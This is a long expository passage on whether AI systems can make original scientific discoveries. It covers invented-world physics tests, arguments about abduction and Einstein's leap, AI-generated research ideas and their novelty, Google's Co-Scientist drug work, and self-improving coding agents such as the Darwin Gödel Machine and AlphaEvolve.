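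In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got the ratio wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. The first world gives a simple example of this mistake. Suppose someone pushes a cart from rest with a constant force, once for one second and once for two. In our world the cart goes four times as far in the second push, but in the invented world it goes only twice as far. A model that states the new rule but answers "four times" is right that the cart goes farther, but it has calculated the distance with the old rule.

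The model passed six of 15 runs, a sample so small that the true pass rate could be anywhere from about one in six to two in three. The scoring is also strict, since a model that got each of three stages right three times in four would get all three right in only about 42% of runs. The model's weakness at the fourth stage, reviewing its own work, is harder to excuse, because it reported no errors in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one.

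Zhang's models could not run experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, published by the UK research funder ARIA in June 2026, describes a system called Albert that can. Albert is a set of language-model agents that share the work of a laboratory. One explores, one proposes hypotheses, one chooses which to test and one runs the experiment. Albert has up to 24 hours to find about five hidden rules in a simulated world, using three to six instruments. With GPT-5.5, it found all five rules of the chemistry world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found only two of these but all the relationships in a world about cause and effect. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, it found no more than three of the five rules with either model. Newer models scored much higher than older ones.

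ARIA's scoring is generous because it counts the best of three runs and does not penalise wrong rules, so an agent that submits 20 guesses loses nothing for 15 bad ones. The results still suggest some failures in Zhang's worlds came from working without feedback. If Albert falls back on the physics it knows, its next measurement contradicts that physics.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, takes an easier approach and restates known scientific advances as puzzles without the field's usual terms. This stops a model from recognising the answer by its name, but the answer may still be in its training data. Tests set in invented worlds avoid that problem, but every hidden rule already fits the designer's concepts, and the instruments often point towards it. These tests therefore show whether a model can give up a law it knows and find another of roughly the same kind, but not whether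 it can find a new kind of law.

### The jump to new axioms

In a letter to Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. The scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks those consequences against experience. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can do every step except the jump. He uses three terms from the philosopher Charles Peirce: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a cause or a new rule that would explain a surprising result.

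Zahavy argues against induction on the grounds that the data of the time gave nobody a reason to look for general relativity. Physicists had confirmed to one part in a billion that an object's inertial mass, which resists a push, equals its gravitational mass, which determines its weight. The only known discrepancy with Newton's theory was in Mercury's orbit, which slowly turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicts. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the discrepancy is less than a ten-millionth of a full turn per orbit. Astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce.

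The same goes for compression, the idea that science looks for the shortest description of the data. Vulcan adds one planet to a theory that physicists already had, while Einstein's solution adds a branch of geometry. The added geometry shortens the overall description only when the theory has many more phenomena to cover, and most of those came later. Kepler's *vis motrix* had much the same problem.

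Zahavy grants that machines can do the deduction, and thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. It might even avoid Einstein's worst mistake. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered equations very close to the final ones but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein returned to the idea two years later and finished the theory in four papers in four weeks. By Zahavy's account, then, a strong enough model might pass Hassabis's test, because the axiom that needed a jump was in print before 1911. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't count against Zahavy, because he had already granted in January that machines can do deduction.

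But he goes further and calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, which means choosing the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. He denies that they can invent a cause for which language has no template yet. He thinks that Einstein did so by imagining bodily experiences such as falling, and recommends world models, which are AI models that simulate how a physical scene changes when somebody acts in it.

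The jump does not seem to need a simulator. Einstein described his falling lift in ordinary words and presumably never tried it. A simulator built on Newton's laws would also show people floating in a falling lift. Every physicist since Newton could have known that all bodies fall alike. Einstein's contribution was to treat this as a clue, and a better simulation wouldn't show which of its many regularities are clues. A learned simulator may also contain no laws, as with the network that predicted orbits so well.

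An AI's recent disproof of the unit distance conjecture falls near the limit Zahavy sets for machines. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on the orbit study, regards the disproof as a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. But Mullainathan also says that the AI, unlike Einstein, drew together ideas already in the mathematical literature. If so, the difference between what machines have done and the jump may be one of degree. Zahavy's argument needs a difference in kind, which he does not show.

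### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree with Zahavy that language models can't make the jump but reject his explanation. They describe two replies to him. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from quantum field theory and a hypothetical particle that carries gravity, using much more deduction and no thought experiment about a lift. Nobody could have done this in 1911, because quantum field theory did not exist. Farmer suggests that the equivalence principle may be an example of a kind of abduction that doesn't require a body, in which somebody recognises that two separately developed ideas are the same.

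Their own example is Max Planck. In classical physics, every frequency of radiation inside a hot oven gets the same share of energy. There is no highest frequency, so the total is infinite, which is absurd. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets of size

E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. High frequencies then need large packets. At 1,500 kelvin, a packet of violet light has about 24 times the typical energy of thermal motion, so violet light receives almost none, and the total stays finite. Planck imagined no bodily experience. He later called the step an "act of desperation".

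Balani and Panda think he was driven by being unable to keep the old assumptions, and they argue that language models lack any equivalent pressure. A system would need a physical mechanism that penalizes errors heavily enough to force a change. Ordinary energy use doesn't qualify. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information always uses some minimum of energy, but a computer uses that energy whether its answer is right or wrong. As evidence, they cite results in which models answered increasingly difficult questions about cause and effect. Accuracy fell from 100% to 17%, while the spread of the models' probabilities over possible answers hardly changed, which means the models stayed about as sure of their answers.

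The history fits their theory less well than they suggest. In October 1900, Planck first found a formula that matched new measurements of radiation. Two months later, he looked for assumptions from which the formula would follow and arrived at packets of energy. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) therefore class the early formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fitted the data before anyone could explain it. On this account, Planck had data and an exact formula to derive, and a machine could also search for altered assumptions that yield a known formula.

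The other historical example weakens the argument. Ludwig Boltzmann defended the existence of atoms against influential opponents and suffered greatly for it, even though he was right. If suffering alone decided which beliefs scientists give up, he would have given up his belief in atoms.

The part of their argument about behaviour holds up, and Zhang's fourth stage supports it, since the models there mostly overlooked their own errors. But the remedy need not involve thermodynamics. In Claude's search on the Riemann hypothesis, the agents tested ideas against a control case for which the hypothesis is false. Many bad ideas failed quickly, and the agents dropped them. A program can force a revision by running a check and stopping if it fails. That works where somebody can write the check. For a theory of gravity in 1911, there would have been little to check against beyond Newton's law in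 weak fields and the orbit of Mercury.

### How much discovery does a training set allow?

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the limit in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. Their method is based on a way to estimate what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Similarly, the share of statements that occur exactly once in a training set indicates how much probability a well-calibrated model should give to statements it has never seen.

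Earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this to explain why language models make things up, as most unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier, a set of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling. Each has a probability of being true that lies between α and β. The chance that a statement from the model is a discovery is then at most

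β × (m + c + s)

where m is the share of statements seen once, c is the model's calibration error, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the true frequencies, and s is a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows. There is also a floor, roughly α × (1 − ρ) × (m − c), where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier.

If m is 5%, α is 0.1, β is 0.2 and ρ is one half, and we ignore the other terms, between 0.25% and 1% of the model's statements will be discoveries. On the frontier, it will produce four to nine falsehoods for every discovery, and it could not say anything new without risking false statements there.

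They tested the theory by training two families of models on data in which they controlled the share of facts that appear only once. One task was to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and another was to modify DNA sequences so that they regulate genes in a given way. A model succeeded if it reproduced a result that came after its training. Models trained on data with a larger share of facts seen once made more discoveries, and this held across different amounts of reasoning. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models badly calibrated.

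The bound limits the rate of discoveries per statement, though, and not what a system can eventually find. At 1%, a thousand attempts yield about ten discoveries, and a reliable verifier can pick them out. The bound also includes the calibration error, c, which may be large for a model rewarded for correct proofs, because developers deliberately train it away from the frequencies in its training text. When c is large, the bound rules out very little. The theory also assumes a fixed set of possible statements. A formula for a new material is a new arrangement of known elements, so the experiments test recombination and not the creation of new concepts.

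General relativity in 1911 would have been at the edge of any frontier, or beyond it. The geometry existed, but few people had reason to think it described gravity. Science this ambitious has a very low α, which implies only that a system should expect a huge number of wrong theories for each right one.

### Most physicists missed it too

None of these arguments proves that a machine can't make such a jump, but no machine has yet made one in physics. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two but put a question mark under the third. They attribute this partly to what people have chosen to build. Early programs such as BACON searched for explicit equations, while the most celebrated recent systems predict protein shapes or the weather without producing any law.

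Human physicists also did poorly at this test. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light waves. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recalls that many physicists, including Michelson, kept believing in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect. A model trained on the physics of 1900 that defended the ether would be agreeing with many experts of that time.

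A single failed run is weak evidence that an AI could not arrive at relativity. But developers can run a system 10,000 times, so its results should be compared with those of the whole profession, which did find relativity. The profession also worked much faster once somebody had posed the problem. By the autumn of 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the final equations of general relativity. A test in which experts choose the problem and describe it to the AI therefore leaves out much of what made Einstein unusual.

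A graded test would be fairer and more useful. Testers could collect many results from the twenty years after a model's cut-off, order them from routine extensions to new theories, and see how far the model gets without hints about which problems have solutions. They could judge each result's difficulty by how many people found it independently at the time. The helicopter would be near the easy end and general relativity near the hard end. The small historical models of 2026 might reach at least one of the results.

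## How original is AI research in the experimental sciences?

Most scientists take a question that their colleagues already recognise, think of a possible answer, test it and publish the result. AI systems now attempt each of these steps. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, distinguishes these systems, which act as research assistants, from AI instruments. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is an instrument because people defined the problem and designed the model to solve it. A research assistant receives an open problem and works out for itself how to answer it. Claims that AI has original ideas about nature mostly concern research assistants.

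### How the AI Scientist produces a paper

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, automates a whole project. It studies machine learning, so all its experiments run on a computer. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe one version that starts from code people have written and another that writes its own. The second version works like this:

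1. A person gives it a broad theme. A language model writes proposals, each with a problem, a method and an expected result. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. The system writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, it may try a repair, and if the code works, it tries variations. It first gets a basic version running, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes components one at a time to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best result as the starting point for the next.
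3. It writes the paper from its notes and graphs, and searches the database again for work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a verdict.

This takes from several hours to more than fifteen. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the resulting papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which. Two of the three papers scored too low for acceptance. The other scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough to be accepted, and the researchers withdrew it as planned.

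The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so three average papers would have produced about two acceptances. People had also selected the three from the system's output, picking the most promising results at every stage. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code did what the idea required and that the formatting was right, but they changed nothing in the papers. The team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Common faults included naive ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations.

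Yamada and colleagues also report that the papers improve with each generation of language models. This trend is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the automated reviewer, which accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Human reviewers made that mistake 17% of the time in a comparable experiment.

### A blind comparison, before and after the work

A reviewer can accept a sound paper whose idea is not very new. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested novelty directly in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, to write one idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas for each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts scored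 them without knowing where they came from. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas only in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated on each topic were distinct.

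*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), by the same team, then tested what happens when researchers carry out the ideas. In this study, 43 researchers were each randomly assigned a human or an AI idea and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI.

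| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. With so few projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI scores is unlikely to be. Effectiveness fell because a proposal can promise more than the method delivers. Novelty also fell by about a point, although the method had not changed, which suggests that the AI proposals had sounded newer than they were.

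Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The drop in scores is still a reason to be cautious about any study in which experts only read the ideas.

### Borrowed methods

Some AI ideas seem new because the reader has not seen the source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for it. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents, all new proposals, with a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system. The other 14 were examples that earlier projects had chosen to showcase, including ten AI Scientist papers.

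The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers who wrote the earlier papers, who confirmed a 4 or a 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach these researchers, the figure was 36%. Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the confirmed cases. Only two documents received a 1.

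The systems had checked for overlap by searching for similar papers and asking a language model to compare them, but this removed only about 1% of proposals. The check is weak because two papers can describe the same method in different words.

The experts did not search human proposals in the same way, so we cannot tell how much worse the AI did than people. Human researchers also reinvent methods they have not heard of. But a person usually has colleagues and reviewers who know the field, and they will quickly lose patience with a system that writes thousands of proposals.

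### Connecting and replacing

A proposal can be original and still belong to a very common type. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared types of idea instead of scoring ideas one by one. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and worked out which four to eight earlier papers had probably inspired each one. They then gave the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers to nine language models and asked for a new idea. Another model sorted the human and AI ideas by the gap they addressed and the method they used.

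About 12% of the human ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of each AI model's ideas. Joining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas. When the researchers reduced each idea to one sentence, the typical verb in the AI ideas was "integrate". People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the specific obstacle in a problem about as precisely as the human authors did, but it still favoured ideas that connected existing work.

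The task itself may encourage this, since the prompt directed models to find gaps across a handful of papers, and connecting the papers is an obvious response. But Chen and colleagues report that neither other prompts nor giving two of the models summaries of the full papers made much difference. The human ideas also had an advantage, because each had already survived months of work and peer review. Researchers who propose replacing part of a method have often seen that part fail, while the models had only read about it.

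With its reasoning mode switched on, one small model connected lines of work in 71% of its ideas, up from 50%. A second model showed a smaller increase.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models for hypotheses about puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had the scientists who wrote the preprints rate them. Ordinary chat models produced hypotheses similar to one another, but those from reasoning models were as varied as the human ones.

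The two studies measured different things. Bao and colleagues pooled hypotheses from seven reasoning models and measured how far apart they were in meaning. Two hypotheses about different proteins are far apart on that measure, even if both take the form "A acts on B through C". Chen and colleagues counted the forms. So reasoning models may well vary the content of their ideas while relying on fewer forms, although differences in the models and fields studied could also explain the results.

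Bao and colleagues found that the models rarely proposed that an expected effect does not exist. Human authors did so in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. Journals publish few negative results, so the models have seen few examples. This matters for generativity because dropping a supposed cause sometimes makes room for a better theory, as it did with the ether.

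Giving a model different papers to read may make its ideas more varied. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compares ideas that a model writes from the same papers with ideas it writes from different selections. Supplying papers made the ideas from any one selection more alike, but changing the selection could produce more variety. A system that runs the same search every time will therefore tend to produce similar ideas.

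### Theories from the literature

Individual hypotheses are a small part of science, and an AI system could in principle read a whole field and propose a scientific model of it. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a system built to do this for research on AI and language. It collects up to 100 papers on a question, extracts the relevant findings from each, and has a language model write theories to explain them. Each theory consists of laws, the conditions under which they should hold, and the evidence for them. Theorizer produced 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers.

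Testing that many theories with new experiments would have cost far too much, so the researchers let the system use papers published up to June 2025 and compared its theories with papers from the following six months. A language model turned each law into predictions and decided whether the later papers supported or contradicted them. The researchers tried one instruction that stressed accuracy and another that stressed novelty, and also had the model write theories from memory alone.

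| Instruction and source | Laws that later papers tested | Average support where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from papers | 51% | 90% |
| Accuracy, from memory | 45% | 88% |
| Novelty, from papers | 16% | 61% |
| Novelty, from memory | 4% | 34% |

Reading the papers helped most when the model was asked to be original. That request also made its predictions much less reliable, and later papers tested few of them, so most of the novel laws have been neither supported nor refuted. Checking predictions against later papers favours theories about what other researchers were already planning to study, because nobody else would have a reason to test the predictions of a theory with a new concept. The published literature therefore only partly fills the verifier gap. Journals' preference for positive results probably also raised the support figures.

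Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) had a cleaner way to check theories, though on a narrower subject, in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They asked 73 social scientists and 25 AI models which features of an academic paper predict that it discusses racial or gender inequality, and what theory would explain the pattern. They then compared the predictions with a statistical analysis of a large collection of papers.

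The AI models matched or outperformed individual people on most of these tasks. Independent raters, who did not know who had written each theory, also preferred the AI theories, which contained more causal links and more latent variables (hidden causes that nobody measures directly). But the extra parts did not make the predictions more accurate, and people got more accuracy out of simpler theories. A latent variable is the closest thing in this study to a new concept. By the test of description length, many of the AI's additions would not have shortened the description of the data enough to offset the length they added to the theory.

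Human predictions also varied more than AI predictions, and their errors partly cancelled when combined. For predictions of which features mattered for racial inequality, combining raised the human score from 0.41 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect, but the AI score only from 0.42 to 0.48.

### Old drugs for leukaemia

Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, works on biology and medicine, where a test needs a laboratory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A person types in a research goal. One group of agents searches the literature and writes hypotheses, another criticises them using web searches, and a third stages debates between pairs of hypotheses to decide which is better. Each hypothesis has a rating, like a chess player's, that rises or falls with the results of its debates. Other agents rewrite the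 promising hypotheses and feed the patterns of success and failure into the next round.

The system's main test was acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the blood. The aim was to find existing drugs that might treat it. The work divided up like this:

| Step | Co-Scientist | People |
|---|---|---|
| Question | | Chose the disease and the goal of reusing old drugs |
| Candidates | Proposed and ranked drugs, with reasons | Supplied a list of 2,300 approved drugs |
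| Selection | | Oncologists read the top 30 and picked five |
| Experiment | Helped to choose the types of cell | Designed and ran the tests |
| Next step | Suggested which patients might benefit | Would have to decide on any trial |

Three of the five drugs inhibited the leukaemia cells and two had little or no effect. This is a good result for a search that needed few resources, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the oncologists' own suggestions would have passed the same test. It is also weak evidence of originality, because the drugs that worked already had some laboratory support.

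The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this disease, even in a laboratory. Experts chose the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, had an effect. The figures below are the concentrations needed to halve the growth of each type of cell, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
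| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the TK6 control cells, but the discovery, if it holds up, concerns only one subtype. Two of the four leukaemia types needed more of the drug than the control cells did, so a dose that worked on those types would harm healthy cells first, if TK6 is representative of healthy cells.

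Co-Scientist's proposal to use KIRA6 against this leukaemia recombined existing ideas. Other researchers had already considered the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in the disease, and Co-Scientist noted this and rated its own idea as moderately novel. This fits Google DeepMind's (2026) announcement of the work, which described discovery as depending on a researcher's ability to "connect disparate facts".

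Co-Scientist's most interesting hypothesis came from another test. A research group had discovered, but not yet published, how a certain kind of mobile DNA spreads between very different species of bacteria, carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. This DNA makes its own protein shell. Given a short background and the question, Co-Scientist proposed within two days that the shells attach to tails from many different viruses, each of which can enter different bacteria. This was its top-ranked answer, and it matched the group's finding. The hypothesis is a small scientific model of a process, and the system had no published answer to copy. But people had supplied the question, and recognizing that this DNA's spread needs a special explanation is a large part of the discovery.

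People may also choose to test the less original of the proposed ideas. The oncologists gave priority to drugs with existing evidence about how they work. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists asked whether they would pursue a hypothesis likewise gave more than twice as much weight to its probability of being true as to its novelty.

### The price of a test

At the rates Si and colleagues paid in their study of finished projects, testing 43 research ideas cost about $123,000 in wages, bonuses and reviewers' fees, not counting computing, even though experiments in that field mostly involve sending questions to a language model. Their system had produced roughly 1,400 distinct ideas across the seven topics, and carrying them all out at 103 hours each would take one person about 70 years of full-time work.

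Claude, by contrast, could try 650 ideas for the Riemann hypothesis, and the failures used up only computing time. A system for mathematics can also learn from many exact checks of its work. Co-Scientist's leukaemia work produced only eight results on single drugs and seven on combinations. With so few, the system has to improve its ideas using a language model's opinion of them, which is quicker to get. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of its ideas rose the longer it ran, but those ratings come from its own tournament. When experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 of the goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where a system no better than the others would average 2.5.

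The laboratory test is only a substitute for a trial in patients. Binimetinib, one of the drugs that worked on the cells, stopped the growth of most leukaemia types at very low concentrations, but it had limited effect in an earlier trial on patients with a relapsed form of the disease. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, however, Co-Scientist recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group much closer to the one in that trial. Only another trial could show whether either recommendation is right.

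Nature published the work on 19 May 2026 together with a paper on Robin, another multi-agent system that proposes treatments and follow-up experiments. According to Nature Asia (2026), both teams say a scientist would always be involved, and the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

Automated laboratories could make the early tests much faster, and experiments on a computer are already fast, but the results still have to be checked. Jansen and colleagues recall that only 30% of the discoveries made by CodeScientist, an earlier system that runs its own computer experiments, survived an expert examination that included a review of the code and a repeat of the experiment. In medicine the last test is also the slowest, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients get better.

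## Can AI systems improve AI models?

Experiments on AI models can be much faster than medical trials. An agent can change how a small model is trained, run the training on one chip and measure the result within an hour. If AI systems can do original science at all, AI research should be one of the easier fields for them. A better AI model might also be better at making the next one.

An AI system can improve AI in at least three ways. It can improve the software around a language model, such as the tools the model can call and the instructions it receives. It can improve the training that sets the model's weights. It can also decide which lines of research are worth pursuing. The results get harder to score in that order, because new software can be tested overnight on a set of programming tasks, but no such test exists for a choice of research direction.

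### Agents that rewrite their own software

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program called a Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will be an improvement. Nobody can prove such a thing about a language-model agent. Whether a new search tool helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool that suits one agent may confuse another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with tests. Their system works like this:

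1. It starts with an archive containing one agent. This is the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.
2. It picks an agent from the archive to be a parent. Agents that score well and have few offspring are the likeliest choices, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into its own code.
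4. The system runs the new agent on the tasks. If the agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents added features including better editing tools and a way to review their own work.

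The archive improved the search. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a greedy version reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench. Some changes that look useless at first become valuable when a later agent builds on them, so Cao and Yang want AI systems to keep unpromising concepts for a while.

All the improvement was in the software. The language model's weights never changed, and people set the tasks and the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming tasks gets better at editing itself, since self-editing is also programming. Their system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the edits, which is some evidence for this assumption.

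Later systems changed how the search picks parent agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by both its own score and its descendants' performance. It solved 34 tasks (56.7%) in a 60-task SWE-bench set. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a 2026 system using the open language model Qwen3.6-35B solved 47 tasks (78.3%) in a set with the same name and 93.3% of Polyglot.

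These scores don't reliably show which method of self-improvement works best. The systems used different language models, and a stronger model raises the score without any self-improvement. With only 60 tasks, chance could easily shift a result by six points. The choice of tasks also affects the score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports 71.0% for the same Huxley-Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified.

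Other projects let AI systems change parts that Zhang and colleagues held fixed. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the evolving verifier is a reviewer agent that gives the coding agent early feedback. The full Polyglot tests still come afterwards, so people keep control of the final standard.

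None of this work clearly contains a new concept. One self-improving agent, SICA, wrote itself a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. The tool was worth writing because it shortens many later tasks. But programmers have had such tools in their editors for decades, and SICA's language model was almost certainly trained on text about them.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The same kind of search can work on the programs that train a model. Its best-known form began in pure mathematics with FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in January 2024. FunSearch's main success was with cap sets. The problem uses a grid that wraps around at its edges, with points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line. Players of the card game Set look for such lines in four dimensions.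 Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set for each number of dimensions.

People wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They left blank the function that decides the priorities. FunSearch then repeated this cycle:

1. It took two earlier versions of the function that had scored well and put them in a prompt, the worse one first.
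2. It asked a language model to write the next version.
3. It ran the whole program with the new function. The score was the size of the resulting cap set, and programs that crashed or broke the rules were thrown away.
4. It stored the survivors in several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success could not take over the entire search. From time to time it emptied the worst islands and restocked them from the best.

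FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions after about a million calls to the language model. The largest previously known had 496 points. Because the result was a short program, mathematicians could also read it and look for patterns.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies this method to much longer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator that scores candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle. The system draws programs and prompts from its database, language models propose changes to the code, and the evaluator scores the programs that compile. Only the correct, top-ranked programs go back into the database. To keep them varied, AlphaEvolve can use islands or save the best program of each type, such as the best short one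 and the best long one.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the language model the generator, which introduces variation by "mutating" the better programs. A random change to a program usually breaks it, a problem that held back Lenat's EURISKO for years, but a language model is trained on so much code that a good share of its changes make sense.

Writing the evaluator is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the goals and constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only by seeing what the system did with their first specification.

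Google has used AlphaEvolve on several parts of its AI infrastructure. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design, and the kernels that multiply matrices (large tables of numbers). Training a language model consists mostly of such multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had sped up one kernel used to train its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so an AI model helped to train its successors.

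The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the time would take 69 separate savings of 1% each. A saving like this is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it doesn't start a self-reinforcing cycle of improvement.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This makes training slightly faster but doesn't change what the model learns.

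Better training data has improved small models much more than better training recipes have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Newer collections reduced the computation needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12. Newer recipes, which included changes such as the design of the network, reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of better designs was to make very large models trainable.

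Improving data is a promising task to automate. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that many past improvements look like things an automated researcher could find by trying different data and measuring the result. The automated researcher could keep a data filter that works even if nobody understands why it does.

### Twenty-eight researchers against Claude

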